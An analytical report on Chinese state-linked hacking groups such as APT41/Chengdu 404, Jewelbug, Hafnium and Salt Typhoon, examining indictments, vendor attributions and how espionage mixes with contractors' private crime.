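Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* was published in 2019 under the name of FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time. It traces the group's activity from 2012, when some members were breaking into video game companies, mainly for money. By 2014 the group was also spying, and it continued to do both.

Some of APT41's targets would have interested only a state customer. The group looked at guests' personal data in a hotel's reservation system two weeks before senior Chinese officials stayed there. It repeatedly targeted call records at telephone companies. In July and August 2016, it sent phishing emails to pro-democracy media in Hong Kong while activists were running for the legislature. Game companies had little that an intelligence service would want, but hackers could make money from them quickly. In one break-in,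 the group created tens of millions of dollars' worth of a popular game's currency in less than three hours and spread it over more than 1,000 accounts, probably to sell it.

Mandiant looked for evidence that the same people were behind both the espionage and the crime, since different victims could mean different hackers. At game companies, APT41 used HOMEUNIX and PHOTO, two pieces of malware that were not publicly available and that otherwise turned up only in Chinese espionage. This is weak evidence that the same individuals were involved, because at least 14 Chinese groups had used HOMEUNIX. A reused email address is better evidence. It was used in August 2016 to send a phishing email to a Taiwanese newspaper, and in June 2018 to send a cryptocurrency exchange an invitation to a fake gambling platform. The address's user also created an online document that passed instructions to APT41's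 malware.

Mandiant also compared the hours when the hackers were active. At game companies they were busiest between 18:00 and 07:00 Chinese time. At other victims they were busiest between 14:00 and 22:00, which is closer to the long working day of Chinese technology firms. Mandiant took this as a sign that the hackers were moonlighting, spying during the day and stealing for themselves at night.

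The hours are weaker evidence than the email address. They summarize years of data rather than record a daily timetable, the two ranges overlap by four hours, and the group prepared some of its criminal malware during its usual espionage hours. Most of the game companies were in East and Southeast Asia, so the hackers may also have preferred to work at night because the companies' administrators were asleep. But a person using the name Zhang Xuguang, whom Mandiant linked to the group, had advertised hacking services on Chinese forums with online hours from 16:00 to 06:00, which fits the moonlighting theory well.

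Mandiant had high confidence that APT41's members spied for the Chinese state and also stole for personal gain. It had only moderate confidence that they were contractors. It reasoned that state employees who used espionage tools for private profit over several years would risk more scrutiny and punishment than contractors would. This assumes that the state watches its own staff closely, which may not be true.

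### The three indictments of September 2020

On 16 September 2020, prosecutors in Washington made public three indictments against seven men. The alleged victims numbered more than 100, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*.

- Jiang Lizhi, Qian Chuan and Fu Qiang were officers of Chengdu 404. Qian was its president, Jiang was vice president for the technical department, and Fu managed its work on large collections of data. The charges include racketeering, which in this case means running a company through a pattern of crimes.
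- Zhang Haoran and Tan Dailin allegedly hacked technology companies and, as an extra source of money, broke into game companies to obtain or create digital items and sell them. Several times they used their access to a game company's network to act against other gangs running the same fraud.
- Wong Ong Hua and Ling Yang Ching, two Malaysian businessmen, allegedly worked with Zhang, Tan and other hackers to profit from break-ins at game companies. They did so through Sea Gamer Mall, a company that Wong had founded.

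Malaysian police arrested Wong and Ling at the request of the United States two days before the announcement. The other five were in China, where the United States could not have them arrested.

Accounts differ on how Zhang and Tan were connected to Chengdu 404. *APT41*, published by the security company Symantec the day after the announcement, reports that both had worked there for a time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of the three officers instead places them at an earlier Chinese company, which advertised an "offensive hacking group" and said some of its clients were government agencies. Jiang also worked at that company, from at least 2007 to 2011, and Zhang was there from 2008 to 2014. Both accounts may be right. In either case, several of the hackers had known each other for years before Jiang, Qian and Fu started at Chengdu 404 in about May 2014.

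The group was probably larger than the list of defendants. Mandiant had linked Zhang Xuguang and someone who used the name Wolfzhi to APT41's early web domains, and neither name is among the seven in the announcement.

### What Chengdu 404 did for customers and for itself

Chengdu 404 openly sold security testing and data analysis. On its website, the company boasted of a "patriotic spirit" and listed the police and the military among its customers. As with i-Soon, no court has tested the case against its officers, but it draws on the company's own records and chats.

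The records include searches from SonarX, a database of social media information that Fu helped develop. In November 2018 Qian saved a chart of people linked to Hong Kong's democracy and independence movements. A search the following month connected an American phone number with a US-funded broadcaster that had covered the Uyghurs, and one in February 2019 was for a Tibetan monk. Prosecutors allege that some of SonarX's data concerned users of an encrypted messaging service that the hackers had broken into. In early 2020 the hackers used rented servers to look up the service's users by phone number, making more than four million queries covering over 200 countries. Few criminals would have a use for this information, but the account of SonarX does not name an agency that ordered the searches.

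Other chats are about cryptojacking, the use of victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. In late 2017 Jiang and a colleague, whom prosecutors call Hacker Four, were using stolen accounts at a European communications company to get into its business customers' networks and install cryptojacking software. Hacker Four said that searching for accounts felt like playing the lottery. Jiang suggested finding targets on stock market websites and recommended well-known French and Italian companies. On 6 December Jiang reported that the software was starting to run on a Singapore network of more than 7,000 machines, and hoped to reach about 10,000 in total.

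The same break-in could serve both purposes. When the two discussed a Hong Kong hotel chain, they first noticed how many machines it had, then thought of looking up the check-in records and joked about blackmailing rich guests. An intelligence service would also want those records, so the choice of victim does not always show what the hackers wanted.

The U.S. Department of Justice says the hackers turned to ransomware in 2020. They encrypted computers at an international charity that fights poverty, a property company with computers in Ohio, and an energy company in Taiwan, where the attack disrupted payment systems for retail customers.

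Chengdu 404 was apparently involved in its employees' private crime, whereas "moonlighting" usually suggests extra work done behind an employer's back. Jiang, a vice president, was directing Hacker Four, and in November 2017 told this colleague to connect to the company's private network for a hacking operation. Prosecutors describe the common goal as commercial success for Chengdu 404 as well as personal gain. If the crime was being hidden from anyone, it was from the company's government customers.

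### Protection by the MSS

The best-known passage in the indictment comes from a chat in June 2012, about two years before the defendants joined Chengdu 404. Jiang advised another hacker, who was worried about the police (the MPS), not to "touch domestic stuff anymore" and claimed to be "very close" to "GA". Prosecutors take "GA" to mean the MSS. The letters could abbreviate the Chinese name of either ministry, but the prosecutors' reading makes more sense because the two hackers then agreed that the connection gave protection from the police "unless something very big happens".

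This boast to a friend is good evidence of what Jiang believed, or wanted the friend to believe, but it does not establish that anyone at the MSS had made such a promise. If Jiang did believe it, noisy crime abroad would have seemed safe to him, since the only danger the two discussed was trouble with the Chinese police.

American officials differed on how closely they tied the hackers to the Chinese state. Rosen, in *Remarks by Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey A. Rosen*, said China had deliberately chosen to let its citizens hack foreigners because the hackers would also help the state. James Dawson of the FBI said the crimes for profit had Beijing's "tacit approval", according to the transcript of the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Division Press Conference* (2020). But Claims Journal (2020) noted that officials stopped short of alleging that the hackers were working on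 Beijing's behalf. According to The China Project's *DOJ sanctions 5 Chinese hackers operating with ‘tacit’ state support*, Michael Sherwin, the acting US attorney in Washington, called them "proxies" for the Chinese government but presented this as a conclusion listeners could draw.

In Maurer's terms, the officials were mostly describing sanctioning, in which the state only permits the hacking. Mandiant had gone further a year earlier, concluding with high confidence that APT41's members carried out espionage for the state. A security company can reach that conclusion from the pattern of victims, but prosecutors might have to defend it in court. They also did not need it to bring charges, because hacking and fraud are crimes no matter who ordered them.

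### Careful break-ins and noisy crime

APT41's supply-chain attacks, which tamper with a supplier's software to reach its customers, required a lot of restraint. In 2017 the group hid malicious code in an update from NetSarang, whose software hundreds of businesses used. The code reached victims in at least 13 countries, but its second stage ran only where the hackers activated it. Mandiant never saw that second stage at a victim and knew of only one reported case, in Hong Kong.

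In 2018 hackers altered the tool that updates ASUS computers. More than 50,000 machines installed the altered version, which was designed to fetch further malware on only about 600 of them. A backdoor reportedly followed. Mandiant attributed the backdoor to APT41 but could not confirm that the group had altered the tool.

Every computer infected this way gives someone a chance to find the malicious code, but finding it does not reveal which victims the hackers were after. In a phishing campaign, by comparison, the list of recipients shows whom they were targeting.

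Ransomware has to be noticed, because a victim who does not see the demand will not pay. Hackers want cryptojacking to go on for as long as possible, but it can attract attention because it slows down computers and works best on thousands of them at once. The examples below, from Mandiant and the indictment, show the range.

| Operation | Apparent purpose | How noticeable it was |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messaging company | Source code and data on users | Access from March 2015 or earlier until 2020 |
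| ASUS update tool (APT41's role in altering it unconfirmed) | Uncertain | Over 50,000 computers infected, about 600 selected |
| Singapore network, 2017 | Cryptojacking | Over 7,000 machines on the network |
| Anti-poverty charity, 2020 | Ransom | Ransom note 15 days after the break-in |

The group was not always more careful when it spied than when it stole. One of its most selective operations, the ASUS case, may have been a step toward theft, because the backdoor contained references to games and Mandiant thought it was probably meant for the game industry. Some of the likely espionage was crude. In November 2019, for example, the hackers used a free phishing tool to email people at three Hong Kong universities.

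In 2019 and 2020 they also carried out what prosecutors call a "massive campaign" to exploit newly published software flaws before victims could install the fixes. Attacking so many organisations made the campaign more likely to be discovered than a supply-chain attack. But it was probably harder to trace, because the hackers mostly used publicly available tools, which contained fewer clues to who they were.

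The hackers were sloppy at times in both their espionage and their crime. APT41's attempt to install ransomware at a game company failed because of a typing error. Researchers at the security company Secureworks found that two domains from the group's activity in 2013 were still in use in 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *More Details Emerge on Operations, Members of Chinese Group APT41*. According to the indictment, the hackers rented a server in California from about 2014 to 2017 and used it in intrusions at the messaging company, a hardware manufacturer and two game companies. Reusing the server left evidence for prosecutors, but it didn't get the hackers caught at the time, and they stayed in the messaging company's systems for nearly five years.

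### How crime exposed the hackers and obscured the sponsor

Stealing for profit gave investigators more ways to identify the people in APT41. Mandiant identified Zhang Xuguang partly through more than a dozen web domains imitating games or companies that game developers trusted. Each time the group used its private malware at a game company, another security team had a chance to find a copy. The hackers also worked with partners in Malaysia to profit from game currency, and those partners were the only defendants the police could arrest.

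This exposure also hurt the espionage. In September 2020 the FBI seized hundreds of accounts, servers and domain names that the defendants had used, and Microsoft and other companies blocked the hackers' access and closed accounts. Any Chinese government customer relying on the same infrastructure would have lost it.

Although the crime helped to expose the hackers, it also made it harder to prove whom they worked for, and so easier for the state to deny its role. The China Project reports that security companies had tracked the group for years without proving that it worked for the Communist Party, partly because some of its victims made no sense as targets for an intelligence service or a military unit. There is little sign that anyone intended the crime as cover. In the chats that prosecutors quote, Jiang and Hacker Four talk about profits, and neither mentions disguising anything.

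If the government tolerated the thefts, it may also have gained more skilled hackers. Mandiant thinks that APT41 learned how to get into the systems where developers build their products by breaking into game companies, and later used those skills to tamper with software updates. The hackers also used at least 19 digital certificates stolen from game companies to make malware look like legitimate software.

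### One group or two teams

Symantec tracks APT41 as two separate teams, Grayfly and Blackfly. It links the officers of Chengdu 404 with Grayfly, which has spied on many industries in Asia, Europe and North America. It links the Malaysian businessmen with Blackfly, which has been active since at least 2010 and is best known for attacks on game companies. Symantec regards Zhang Haoran and Tan Dailin as the link between the teams.

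If Symantec is right, only a few people may have worked on both teams, and the name APT41 makes the overlap look bigger than it was. But the teams do not divide cleanly between espionage and crime. Symantec itself saw Blackfly attack semiconductor, telephone and drug companies, and prosecutors accuse Chengdu 404, on the Grayfly side, of cryptojacking and ransomware. The tools overlap too. At an American hardware manufacturer in January 2017, the hackers allegedly installed both Winnti, which Symantec associates with Blackfly, and PoisonPlug, which it associates with Grayfly. However many teams there were, Chengdu 404 is accused of both espionage and private crime.

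Reports of APT41 activity continued after the indictments. In July 2024 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2024) described the group exporting data from Oracle databases and uploading large amounts of stolen material to Microsoft's OneDrive storage service. By April 2025 Symantec was including a third team, Redfly, with Grayfly and Blackfly in an "APT41 nexus". Symantec's *Relentless Force* (2025) also warns that Chinese groups increasingly overlap, which can make it hard to attribute an attack confidently to one of them. It suggests that possible reasons include changes of staff, reorganisation or the use of contractors. Google was still tracking APT41 in July 2026, when it renamed the group.

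APT41 is still active six years after the charges, but its members may not be the same people. Teams may have inherited the original group's tools, and members may have moved to other companies; one Chengdu 404 researcher applied for a job at i-Soon. It is therefore risky to assume that today's APT41 has the same habits as the indicted hackers, including private crime.

### Private profit, approved income or cover

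A hacker with espionage tools may commit ordinary crimes for several reasons. The hacker may be making money privately. The state may have approved the crime, either as part of the hacker's pay or to fund operations. Or the crime may be a cover for spying, meant to destroy evidence or mislead investigators.

Each explanation predicts different evidence. A hacker who wants private profit should choose victims who can pay and make a real effort to collect. If the state approved the crime, there might be signs of officials taking a share or setting limits. If the crime is a cover, the victim should be worth spying on, and the attack should hide what the spies did there.

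Private profit best explains most of APT41's crimes. A charity and a property company in Ohio are unlikely targets for espionage, and the chats are about income. The attack on the Taiwanese energy company is harder to judge, because disrupting Taiwan's economy could also suit Beijing. Officials may well have known about some of the crime and tolerated it, but that doesn't mean they approved it as a source of income.

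Symantec's *China-linked Espionage Tools Used in Ransomware Attacks* weighs the same explanations in a newer case. Between July 2024 and January 2025, someone used a distinctive set of tools against four government bodies in southeastern Europe and Southeast Asia and, briefly, a telephone company. The tools included a version of the PlugX backdoor that Symantec associates only with Chinese espionage. In late November 2024, an attacker used the same tools against a medium-sized software company in South Asia, encrypted its computers with RA World ransomware, and demanded $2 million, or $1 million if the company paid within three days.

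Symantec thought the attacker was unlikely to be raising money for state operations. North Korean hackers often steal for this purpose, but Chinese espionage groups have no similar history. Symantec also doubted that the ransomware was a cover, because it did a poor job of hiding the espionage tools and the company was not strategically important. The attacker also seems to have spent time corresponding with the victim, as someone who wanted the money would. Symantec concluded that the most likely culprit was one person using an employer's tools to earn money on the side.

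That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on a single ransomware attack, and nobody has publicly identified the attacker or the employer. The headline of Dark Reading's *Chinese APT 'Emperor Dragonfly' Moonlights With Ransomware* (2025) goes further by naming a known Chinese group, but Symantec reported only some links to that group, including a Chinese-made tool the group had used before.

Symantec came to a different view of a 2025 attack in which hackers used the Fog ransomware along with unusual surveillance tools. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal Use of Uncommon Tools by Fog Ransomware*, Symantec's analysts believed espionage may have been the main aim, with the ransomware providing both cover and extra income. Because the same attack can have both motives, investigators have to look at each case separately.

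### Jewelbug's espionage and cryptocurrency fraud

The most detailed recent case is Jewelbug, a group in China that Symantec believes hacks for hire. Symantec published its findings on 13 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Link 'Jewelbug' Chinese APT to Hack-for-Hire Operations*. The group spied on governments and armed forces in the Middle East and Asia. It also stole logins from customers of cryptocurrency exchanges by running fake versions of the exchanges' websites. Symantec's *Jewelbug* reports that the hackers managed both the spying and the theft from a single control panel.

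In its largest espionage operation, Jewelbug broke into a web-hosting system shared by many government bodies in one Middle Eastern country. By adding one line of code to the webmail pages, it could collect data from users at more than 15 of these bodies. Between February and May 2026, its database recorded more than 2,300 stolen emails and 580,000 stolen browser cookies, the small files that can keep a user logged in to a website.

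Much like i-Soon, Jewelbug took care to avoid detection but was careless about hiding its identity. Every 12 hours its software checked whether security companies had flagged any of its web domains, so that the hackers could stop using them. But the hackers also kept testing their data-stealing software on their own browsers. Symantec's *The Jewelbug Dossier* (2026) reports that the software captured the password to their control panel, the secret code for its two-factor login, and their login for a Chinese hacking forum. The fraud business used a single username and password on 44 servers. Symantec also obtained identity documents and a business licence, which led to a company in Hunan province that openly sells search-engine marketing.

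Symantec is highly confident that the company's legal representative ran the fraud. It has not established whether this person took part in the spying, and thinks it more likely that the marketing business supplied the spies with access, infrastructure and ways to deliver malware. This does not fit well with Symantec's other statement that the same small team ran both operations. A shared control panel is strong evidence that the spies and the fraudsters cooperated, but they may have been different people. Symantec does not name a government agency as Jewelbug's customer.

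State approval seems an especially poor explanation for this fraud. The fake sites were for Chinese speakers, hundreds of them had Chinese web addresses, and the group used automated searches to raise their rankings on Baidu, China's main search engine, so many of the victims were probably in China. Jiang had warned a friend in 2012 to avoid this kind of domestic crime, and a connection with the MSS might not have protected anyone who committed it. Cover is also an unconvincing explanation, because running the fraud from the same panel as the espionage made the two easier to connect. The remaining explanation is private profit, earned by either the spies themselves or a business partner.

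Cisco's security researchers have since found what may be another part of the same operation. Greig (2026), in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, reports that they identified 16 organisations in eight Asian countries that hackers had attacked or targeted with Antino, Jewelbug's main backdoor, between September 2025 and July 2026. They saw overlaps with the activity that Symantec had described, but thought this campaign was meant to gather intelligence. Someone who investigated only these victims would have had little reason to suspect that the hackers might also be involved in cryptocurrency fraud.

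## Hafnium: contractors under close direction and the 2021 Exchange server attacks

Hafnium is a Chinese hacking group best known for its attacks on Microsoft Exchange Server, software that many organisations use to run their own email. Microsoft publicly named the group in March 2021 and renamed it Silk Typhoon in April 2023. US prosecutors say that two of its hackers, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, worked for private companies in Shanghai and carried out orders from Chinese intelligence officers. By contrast, i-Soon and Chengdu 404 often picked their own victims. If loose control makes contractors noisy, Xu and Zhang should have been quieter than those two firms. Whether they were is disputed, because many other hackers began using the same Exchange flaws shortly before Microsoft published a fix.

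### Two companies and a Shanghai intelligence bureau

A grand jury in Texas charged Xu and Zhang in November 2023, but the charges stayed secret until July 2025. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu* (2023) alleges that the Shanghai State Security Bureau, a branch of the MSS, directed the hacking from February 2020 to June 2021. Prosecutors identify two of the bureau's officers, but only by number. Xu was a general manager at Shanghai Powerock Network, where he allegedly worked on the bureau's tasks and supervised other hackers. Zhang allegedly did much the same at Shanghai Firetech and coordinated the work with Xu. Prosecutors call Powerock one of many "enabling" companies.

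SentinelOne places i-Soon in the lowest tier of Chinese contractors, Chengdu 404 a step higher, and Xu and Zhang among those closest to the government. The ranking of Xu and Zhang depends heavily on the indictment, because SentinelOne found no public contracts between Firetech and a government body. It infers from the officers' specific orders that the bureau had come to trust Firetech. Some MSS offices also run front companies, such as one that the ministry's Hubei branch set up in Wuhan in 2010.

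Zhang and Firetech's future chief executive had earlier co-founded a business whose phone app told students about campus events. How they came to work for the bureau is unclear. Firetech paid insurance for only 32 full-time employees, though its Chongqing subsidiary was probably larger and advertised for up to 25 interns in 2018.

SentinelOne traced several patents to Hafnium-linked firms, including Firetech's patents for tools that collect data from Apple computers, routers and household appliances. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne said Firetech "serves other offensive missions not tied to the Hafnium cluster", according to The Record's *Patents by Silk Typhoon-linked company shed light on Beijing’s offensive hacking capabilities*. The evidence is indirect, and SentinelOne accepts that Firetech may never have used the tools in an operation. But if Cary is right, the Exchange attacks are a poor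 sample of Firetech's work, because they are the part that became famous.

### Orders for COVID-19 research

The first intrusions prosecutors describe took place at the start of the pandemic. Around 19 February 2020, Xu allegedly told a bureau officer that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. About three days later, the officer told him to access specific mailboxes belonging to virologists and immunologists researching COVID-19. Xu later confirmed that he had obtained their contents, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*.

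Xu was therefore already inside the network when the officer chose the mailboxes. The announcement does not specify whether an officer had also chosen the university. Either way, the second order told Xu exactly what to take, whereas an i-Soon employee hacking on speculation had to guess what might sell.

The Record reports that the department obtained emails in which Xu confirmed the theft to the bureau. Such emails would be direct evidence of supervision, which analysts usually have to infer from the choice of victims. They would also mean that careful direction did not stop someone from leaving a written record that US investigators could obtain.

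### From a few intruders to a flood

The Exchange flaws were zero-days when Hafnium began to use them. Intruders did not need a password, so they could attack any organisation with an unpatched server reachable from the internet. The dates below come from SentinelOne and the Justice Department.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 or January 2021 | Hafnium begins exploiting the flaws. Prosecutors give the earlier date and SentinelOne the later one. |
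| 5 January 2021 | A researcher in Taiwan known as Orange Tsai announces the discovery of a powerful flaw, later confirmed to be among those Hafnium used. |
| 30 January | Xu allegedly tells Zhang that he has broken into a second university in southern Texas. |
| 23 February | Microsoft privately warns selected security companies and shares code that demonstrates an attack. |
| 28 February | Other Chinese state-linked groups and criminals begin attacking on an immense scale. Xu allegedly reports his successes to an officer. |
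| 2 March | Microsoft publicly describes the campaign and blames state-sponsored hackers in China. |
| 10 March | The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publish joint advice for victims. |
| April | The Justice Department announces a court-approved operation to clean up hundreds of US computers. |
| July | The United States and its allies attribute the campaign to the MSS. |

Xu and his colleagues also allegedly broke into a global law firm with an office in Washington and searched its mailboxes for information on specific American policy makers and government agencies. Their search terms included "Chinese sources", "MSS" and "HongKong". The results would be of little use to a thief with no government customer, but relevant to the Shanghai bureau, whose duties include counterintelligence.

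After breaking in, the hackers installed web shells so they could return. Microsoft's fix closed the original flaws but did not remove these programs, and at the end of March hundreds of them were still on US servers. The FBI then obtained a court's permission to remove them from the victims' computers. SentinelOne describes this as the first authorisation of its kind to remove web shells en masse.

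### How much of the noise was Hafnium's

The Justice Department called the campaign "indiscriminate" when it announced Xu's arrest in July 2025. In the same announcement, Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that China had targeted more than 60,000 US organisations through Hafnium and victimised more than 12,700, or about one in five. If Xu, Zhang and their colleagues were responsible for all of these intrusions, close direction did not keep their hacking quiet.

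SentinelOne disagrees with this picture. It says that Hafnium had stealthy access to US government email and that the public often blames the group for later attacks by less capable hackers. These hackers used the flaws opportunistically, for purposes ranging from espionage to ransomware, and many left web shells of their own.

The order of events supports SentinelOne's view. Hafnium had been using the flaws for at least four weeks, and perhaps for more than two months, before the number of attackers jumped. The victims that prosecutors describe in detail also seem to have been chosen deliberately, since the hackers targeted a law firm and searched for specific subjects. But prosecutors would naturally pick their clearest examples, and many other victims may have had no obvious intelligence value.

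SentinelOne gives no count of Hafnium's own victims before 28 February, so "stealthy" could describe a few dozen intrusions or several thousand. The group may also have joined the rush of attacks at the end, since hackers who expect to lose a zero-day within days have good reason to use it on as many servers as possible and sort through the results later.

The FBI's figure has a different weakness because it does not distinguish between attackers. Leatherman again attributed the whole total to Hafnium when Xu arrived in Texas in April 2026, but neither announcement explains how the FBI assigned victims to the group. The indictment more narrowly places the defendants "at the forefront" of the campaign. Its word "indiscriminate" comes from the condemnation by governments and security companies, who were describing the attacks as a whole.

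The Justice Department also repeated, almost word for word, its statement from four months earlier that Chinese contractors "cast a wide net" and then look for something to sell. That description fits i-Soon and the freelancers charged at the same time better than it fits Xu, whom an officer allegedly told to target particular people's mailboxes. *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, is slightly more cautious, stating that the approach "can result in" more victims, where the Washington statement has "results in."

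In *Adam Kozy Testimony*, written for a US congressional commission on China, Kozy (2022) said that the exploitation of Exchange "opened attack surfaces to a more public audience". Even a selective group that enters few servers itself can set off a much larger wave of attacks if its method gets out.

On this evidence, Hafnium was probably fairly quiet until late February 2021, and other groups caused much of the surge in attacks. The figure of 12,700 therefore counts the campaign's victims and is a poor measure of how noisy Xu and Zhang were. Investigators may get a better measure from a dated count of the web shells that Xu's group installed, which prosecutors say were specific to Hafnium "at the time". That count would show how many servers the group entered before the others arrived.

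### Where the exploit came from and how it spread

Two things are unclear about the exploit, the code or method that took advantage of the flaws. The first is how Hafnium got it. SentinelOne thought it suspicious that Hafnium began its attacks in the same month as Orange Tsai's announcement. Some people suspected Hafnium had broken into the computers of Microsoft employees who handled reports of new flaws. Others wondered whether it had hacked Orange Tsai.

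SentinelOne also asks whether the Shanghai bureau obtained the research and passed it to Xu and Zhang. The bureau could have used an informant at Microsoft or spied on the researcher at close range. An earlier US indictment describes a partial precedent, in which the MSS's Guangdong branch gave malware to its contracted hackers. But no public evidence shows that the Shanghai bureau supplied the Exchange exploit.

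The dates also allow simpler explanations. Orange Tsai must have found the flaw before announcing it, so the announcement does not date the discovery. If prosecutors are right that the attacks began in late 2020, Hafnium was using the flaws before the public knew they had been found. Hafnium could have stolen the research while it was private or found the same flaws independently.

It is also unclear how so many other groups had the exploit by 28 February, two days before Microsoft's public report. Microsoft had warned its partner companies on 23 February, so one of them may have leaked the exploit. Hafnium or the bureau may have shared it with other Chinese groups, perhaps because a fix was coming. Someone may also have copied it by watching an attack. SentinelOne calls the spread unexplained, and the timing alone does not strongly favour any of these explanations.

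Who deserves blame for the noise depends on how the exploit spread. If a security company leaked the code, Xu and Zhang's only part in the flood of attacks was using the flaws first. If the bureau shared the exploit, intelligence officers made the campaign loud, and hiring contractors had little to do with it. If the contractors sold it or gave it away, this would be a clear case of poorly controlled outsiders harming their sponsor. Prosecutors allege none of the three in their announcements.

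### Supervising results

According to the alleged messages of 28 February 2021, Xu reported his successful intrusions, and the officer then told him to get a list of others from a second officer. The bureau apparently kept track of results from more than one source and shared them among its hackers. This is close to delegation in Maurer's sense.

The exchanges that prosecutors quote or summarise are all about targets and results. Officers choose mailboxes and ask which networks are open, but nobody limits the number of servers hacked, checks the web shells or tells Xu to clean up. Officers may have given such instructions in messages that prosecutors did not obtain or did not use. But if the public examples are typical, the bureau could see what its contractors had taken and still know little about the traces they left. Such close direction would reduce pointless break-ins but do little about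 sloppiness.

SentinelOne reports that the Chinese government had previously avoided joint condemnation by the EU, which needs unanimity on foreign policy, by persuading one member state to object. That approach failed after the Exchange attacks. In July 2021 the United States, Britain and the EU issued their first joint statement condemning Chinese hacking, and China responded with a lasting publicity campaign about American hacking. If SentinelOne is right about who caused the flood of attacks, the Chinese government was condemned largely for the actions of groups other than Hafnium.

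### Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, freelancers in the same cluster

US officials say two hackers with a much looser connection to the state, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, also belong to Silk Typhoon. Yin broke into networks, and Zhou, known as "Coldface" and a veteran of the 1990s Green Army, sold what Yin and others stole. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng, Zhou Shuai* covers their activity from June 2018 to November 2020 and describes seven American victims, including a defence contractor, a law firm, a county government, a university's hospital system and a think tank that studies defence policy.

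Yin and Zhou allegedly sold both stolen data and access to networks. Prosecutors say Yin hacked to pay for personal items. Zhou discussed prices, material that seemed to concern an American attack helicopter, and a plan to recruit other hacking groups so that clients could buy a large-scale network attack. The Record reports that only some of the customers had connections to the Chinese government or military. One route to official buyers was through i-Soon. Its executives considered a merger with Zhou's company, Shanghai Heiying, while scolding Zhou for being only a broker.

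The hackers routed their attacks through rented servers to hide where they came from, but Yin was sloppy. On 27 June 2019, according to the indictment, a request to copy data out of the defence contractor's network came from an internet address associated with one of Yin's personal accounts. In early 2020, the hackers sent data from the think tank to a server that was also associated with a personal account of Yin's. Their tools were harder to trace because, during a 2019 campaign, they used publicly available attack code and common web shells instead of distinctive malware.

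Zhou and Yin were not entirely independent. The US Treasury said that in 2020 Zhou seemed to be working from a list of intelligence requirements that "almost certainly originated from" the Communist Party's intelligence services. The list covered targets in the United States, Russia and Western Europe, and the data sought included telephone and border-crossing records. The Justice Department said in March 2025 that the hackers it was charging, some of them freelancers, had worked both at the direction of the two ministries and "on their own initiative". Working from a standing list falls somewhere between direction and initiative, because a freelancer can see what the state is likely to buy without any officer being committed to a particular intrusion.

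Yin's status is especially unclear. According to the Treasury Department, Yin used to work for Shanghai Heiying. The law firm Willkie notes in *OFAC sanctions PRC-based actors for compromising networks of government and private entities* (2025) that the department also regards Yin as affiliated with the MSS. "Affiliated" could mean that the MSS was anything from a regular customer to Yin's employer, and the public statements do not specify which.

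The Treasury itself was hacked from about September to December 2024. The intruders reached its sanctions offices, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and then-Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's computer, according to Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025). Officials say the attack used servers from an account that Yin and others had set up. The group had rented servers for other hacking through the same account and linked ones, so investigators could connect the operations.

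If the allegation is correct, a freelancer reached one of the more sensitive parts of the US government. It is not known whether an official ordered the intrusion or Yin hoped to find a buyer. The Justice Department and the FBI declined to give details in March 2025 because the investigation was continuing. The targets would have interested Beijing either way, since they included the offices that decide whom the United States sanctions.

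The Treasury sanctioned Yin on 17 January 2025 (Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025), only weeks after the breach became public. Xu's name came out more than four years after Microsoft disclosed the Exchange attacks. This difference is weak evidence of which of them hid better, because the charges against Xu had been under seal for 20 months and US prosecutors already knew of Yin. SentinelOne notes that one indictment against Yin dates from 2017.

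SentinelOne thinks Yin probably worked alongside Xu and Zhang, but cannot tell in what role. There is little published evidence for this. US officials use the name Silk Typhoon for all four men, and it covers at least three companies. Zhou sold to whoever would pay, while the Shanghai bureau gave Xu his tasks, so a total for Silk Typhoon would combine freelancers with closely directed contractors and would not show how noisy either group is.

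### Xu's arrest and the case in Texas

Italian police arrested Xu in Milan on 3 July 2025 as he got off a plane from China for a holiday with his wife. Xu denies any part in Chinese government hacking and says the police have the wrong man, according to The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*. Italy extradited him to the United States on 25 April 2026, and he appeared in court in Houston two days later. China's foreign ministry criticised Italy's decision.

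Xu faces nine counts. The Record reported a maximum penalty of 77 years in prison, although the maximums in the Justice Department's announcement add up to 97. Of the Chinese contractors charged in the i-Soon, Chengdu 404 and Hafnium cases, he is the only one known to be in American custody. A trial could bring out evidence about the officers in Shanghai, but if the defence is mistaken identity, the trial may focus mostly on whether Xu was the person behind the accounts.

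Zhang is still at large. In October 2026 the State Department offered $10 million for information on Zhang's whereabouts (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*). Xu's case does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

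## Salt Typhoon: supplier companies, long access and a shared AI hacking tool

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that broke into telephone and internet companies in many countries and stayed in some of their networks for years. Like Hafnium, it has ties to private companies in China. Hafnium's best-known campaign ended in a large number of conspicuous attacks, but Salt Typhoon's victims went a long time without noticing the intrusions. The group therefore doesn't fit well with the view that contractors are usually noisy, although it is unclear how much of the hacking the companies did.

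### Three companies and what they sold

*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025) links at least three companies to a worldwide hacking campaign that began in 2021 or earlier. They are Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. Agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, the US agency for electronic spying, signed the warning in August 2025. It draws on investigations in several countries through July 2025 (CISA, 2025).

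The agencies write that the activity partly overlaps with what security companies track as Salt Typhoon and under four other names, but they do not call the hackers Salt Typhoon themselves. The supplier companies may therefore have supported some hacking outside Salt Typhoon and had no part in some of Salt Typhoon's hacking.

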